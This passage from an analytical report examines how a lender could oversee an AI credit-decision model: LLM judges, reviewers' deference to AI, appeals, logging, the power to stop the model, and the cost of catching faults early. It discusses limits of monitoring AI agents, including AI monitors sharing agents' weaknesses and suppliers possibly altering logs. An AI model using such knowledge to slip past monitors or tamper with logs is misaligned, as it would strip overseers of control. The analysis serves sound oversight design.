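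Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers, in 56 pairings on each of two tests. The judge reduced the number of human checks needed in only six pairings on one test and none on the other. In those six, the judge saved money only if a human check cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. One judge that was right 84% of the time would still have needed four times as many human checks. The best result came from a strong model judging a much weaker one, which doesn't help a lender that already uses the best model available.

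### Reviewers who defer to the model

Most of these checks depend on people who will disagree with the model when it is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested whether people do this in a study of 1,339 teachers in Greece (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which answers were correct. Each exercise clearly deserved either an 8 or a 2. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had.

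When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. That figure is a regression estimate, and the raw averages differ by less. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. This suggests that the lender's reviewers may be especially likely to leave wrongful refusals uncorrected. But the study was an online survey with no real students, and teachers also deferred to harsh marks they thought came from a colleague, giving marks that were off by about 1.4 points on average.

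TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a hiring experiment in which participants without AI chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When an AI system favored one racial group, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Even those who rated the AI as poor changed their choices. Experience may not help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI.

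Encouraging reviewers to overrule the model more often could lead to worse decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites research on 15 service firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to hire worse employees.

Better design seems more promising. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt cases, some with help from an AI system that quoted the documents behind each recommendation. The students with AI were about five percentage points more accurate and a quarter faster, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. But the students had training and up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might check fewer quotations.

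*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form a judgment before they see the model's and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone recheck a sample of their agreements. The lender could also hide the model's decisions from its random reviewers and slip in some files it knows the model got wrong. Reviews would take longer, but the lender would learn how many errors its reviewers miss.

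### Do appeals reach the people harmed?

People who appeal can provide information that no reviewer has. A seasonal worker knows that her job starts again in May, and people in Michigan knew which weeks they had worked. But people appeal only if they suspect that the decision was wrong and think it worth contesting.

Los Angeles debt cases suggest that few people appeal against decisions, even wrong ones. Only 6% of defendants respond when a creditor sues them. Yet Worledge and colleagues examined 188 default judgments and found that the court should have refused 4% because of serious defects and reduced the amount in 10%. Responding to a lawsuit is different from appealing against a loan refusal, but the Board of Veterans' Appeals also reported that more than 92% of its decisions went unchallenged.

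If 6% of the lender's 20,000 wrongly refused seasonal workers appealed, it would receive 1,200 appeals. Those would correct few of the errors directly, but somebody who read 1,200 similar complaints together should notice the fault. Somebody also has to act on the pattern, which Australia's government failed to do with Robodebt.

Appeals almost never reveal wrongful approvals, because applicants don't complain about getting a loan. The cost of appeals depends on how many people file them, including people the lender was right to refuse. Making it easier to appeal would help more of the people harmed, but it would also add the cost of more appeals that fail.

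### Machine speed, logs and the power to stop

Employers usually monitor people through day-to-day supervision and periodic reviews. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that this may not work for AI agents, which can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. They may also take unexpected actions or do work that is hard to evaluate, such as running an online shop. Assigning enough people to watch them would defeat the purpose of using them, and AI monitors can have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. At the lender, the model decides about 19,000 applications between weekly checks, compared with about 20 for an underwriter.

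Software can log everything it does, so another program can check every decision instead of a sample. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that some audit departments already use AI agents this way. Each night, the lender could compare approval rates across income types, or flag every loan that is too large for the borrower's pay. Checking every decision answers much of Kolt's objection for yes-or-no decisions based on stored data. It is a less convincing answer for an agent that negotiates loan terms, because a log can record an offer without showing whether it was sensible.

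Logs can also mislead. The supplier may be able to alter them, and a genuine log may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that kept verified records of public web pages and had to exclude 82 of them because they might be partial. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. Even a full log of Michigan's MiDAS system would have shown the computer averaging quarterly wages with correct arithmetic, although averaging them was itself a mistake.

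Monitoring doesn't fix anything unless someone has the power to stop the model. Kolt points out that stopping an AI agent can be disruptive when a lot depends on it. If the lender switched off its model for a month and had nothing to replace it, about 83,000 applicants would be left waiting, enough work for all 1,000 of its former underwriters. The lender should therefore keep an earlier version ready to use. It also needs to store each application and the model's answer so that it can rerun the decisions later. If a rerun shows a mistake, the lender can reverse a refusal but can't recall a loan that the borrower has already spent.

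### What it is worth to catch a fault early

In the lender's worst year, a common fault makes 40% of the model's decisions wrong, for a total of 400,000 errors. If the lender stops the fault after one month, the total is:

400,000 ÷ 12 + 40,000 × 11 ÷ 12 = 70,000 errors

Random review would probably reveal such a large fault within days, so a month leaves time to confirm it and restore the old version. Rerunning that month's applications could correct up to 30,000 more.

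With a 2% chance of the fault each year, early detection cuts the model's average from 47,200 errors a year to 40,600. The model then averages fewer errors than the underwriters' 50,000 as long as the yearly chance of a fault is below about one in three, compared with 2.8% without early detection. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, early detection takes the model from almost twice as much harm as independent underwriters to about a third less than they do.

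Random review costs $400,000 a year, and an analyst to monitor the model costs another $100,000. On average, these checks prevent about 6,600 errors a year, and the reviewers correct about 400 ordinary ones. That is about $71 per error prevented or corrected. Quality review of the underwriters cost $2 million and corrected about 2,500 errors, or $800 per error.

| Change in assumptions | Errors prevented or corrected a year | Cost of each |
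|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | $71 |
| The fault has a 0.2% yearly chance | 1,060 | $470 |
| Complaints would have revealed the fault after two months anyway | 1,000 | $500 |
| The fault makes 6% of decisions wrong, not 40% | 770 | $650 |
| The checks never reveal the fault | 400 | $1,250 |
| The lender has only 10,000 applications a year | 70 | $1,490 |

The last two rows are the only ones where the checks cost more per error than quality review of the underwriters. One covers a small lender, which has to pay the analyst however few applications it gets. The other covers a fault that nobody can see in the files, such as wrong predictions about defaults in a recession. Such a fault could last all year however many files the reviewers read.
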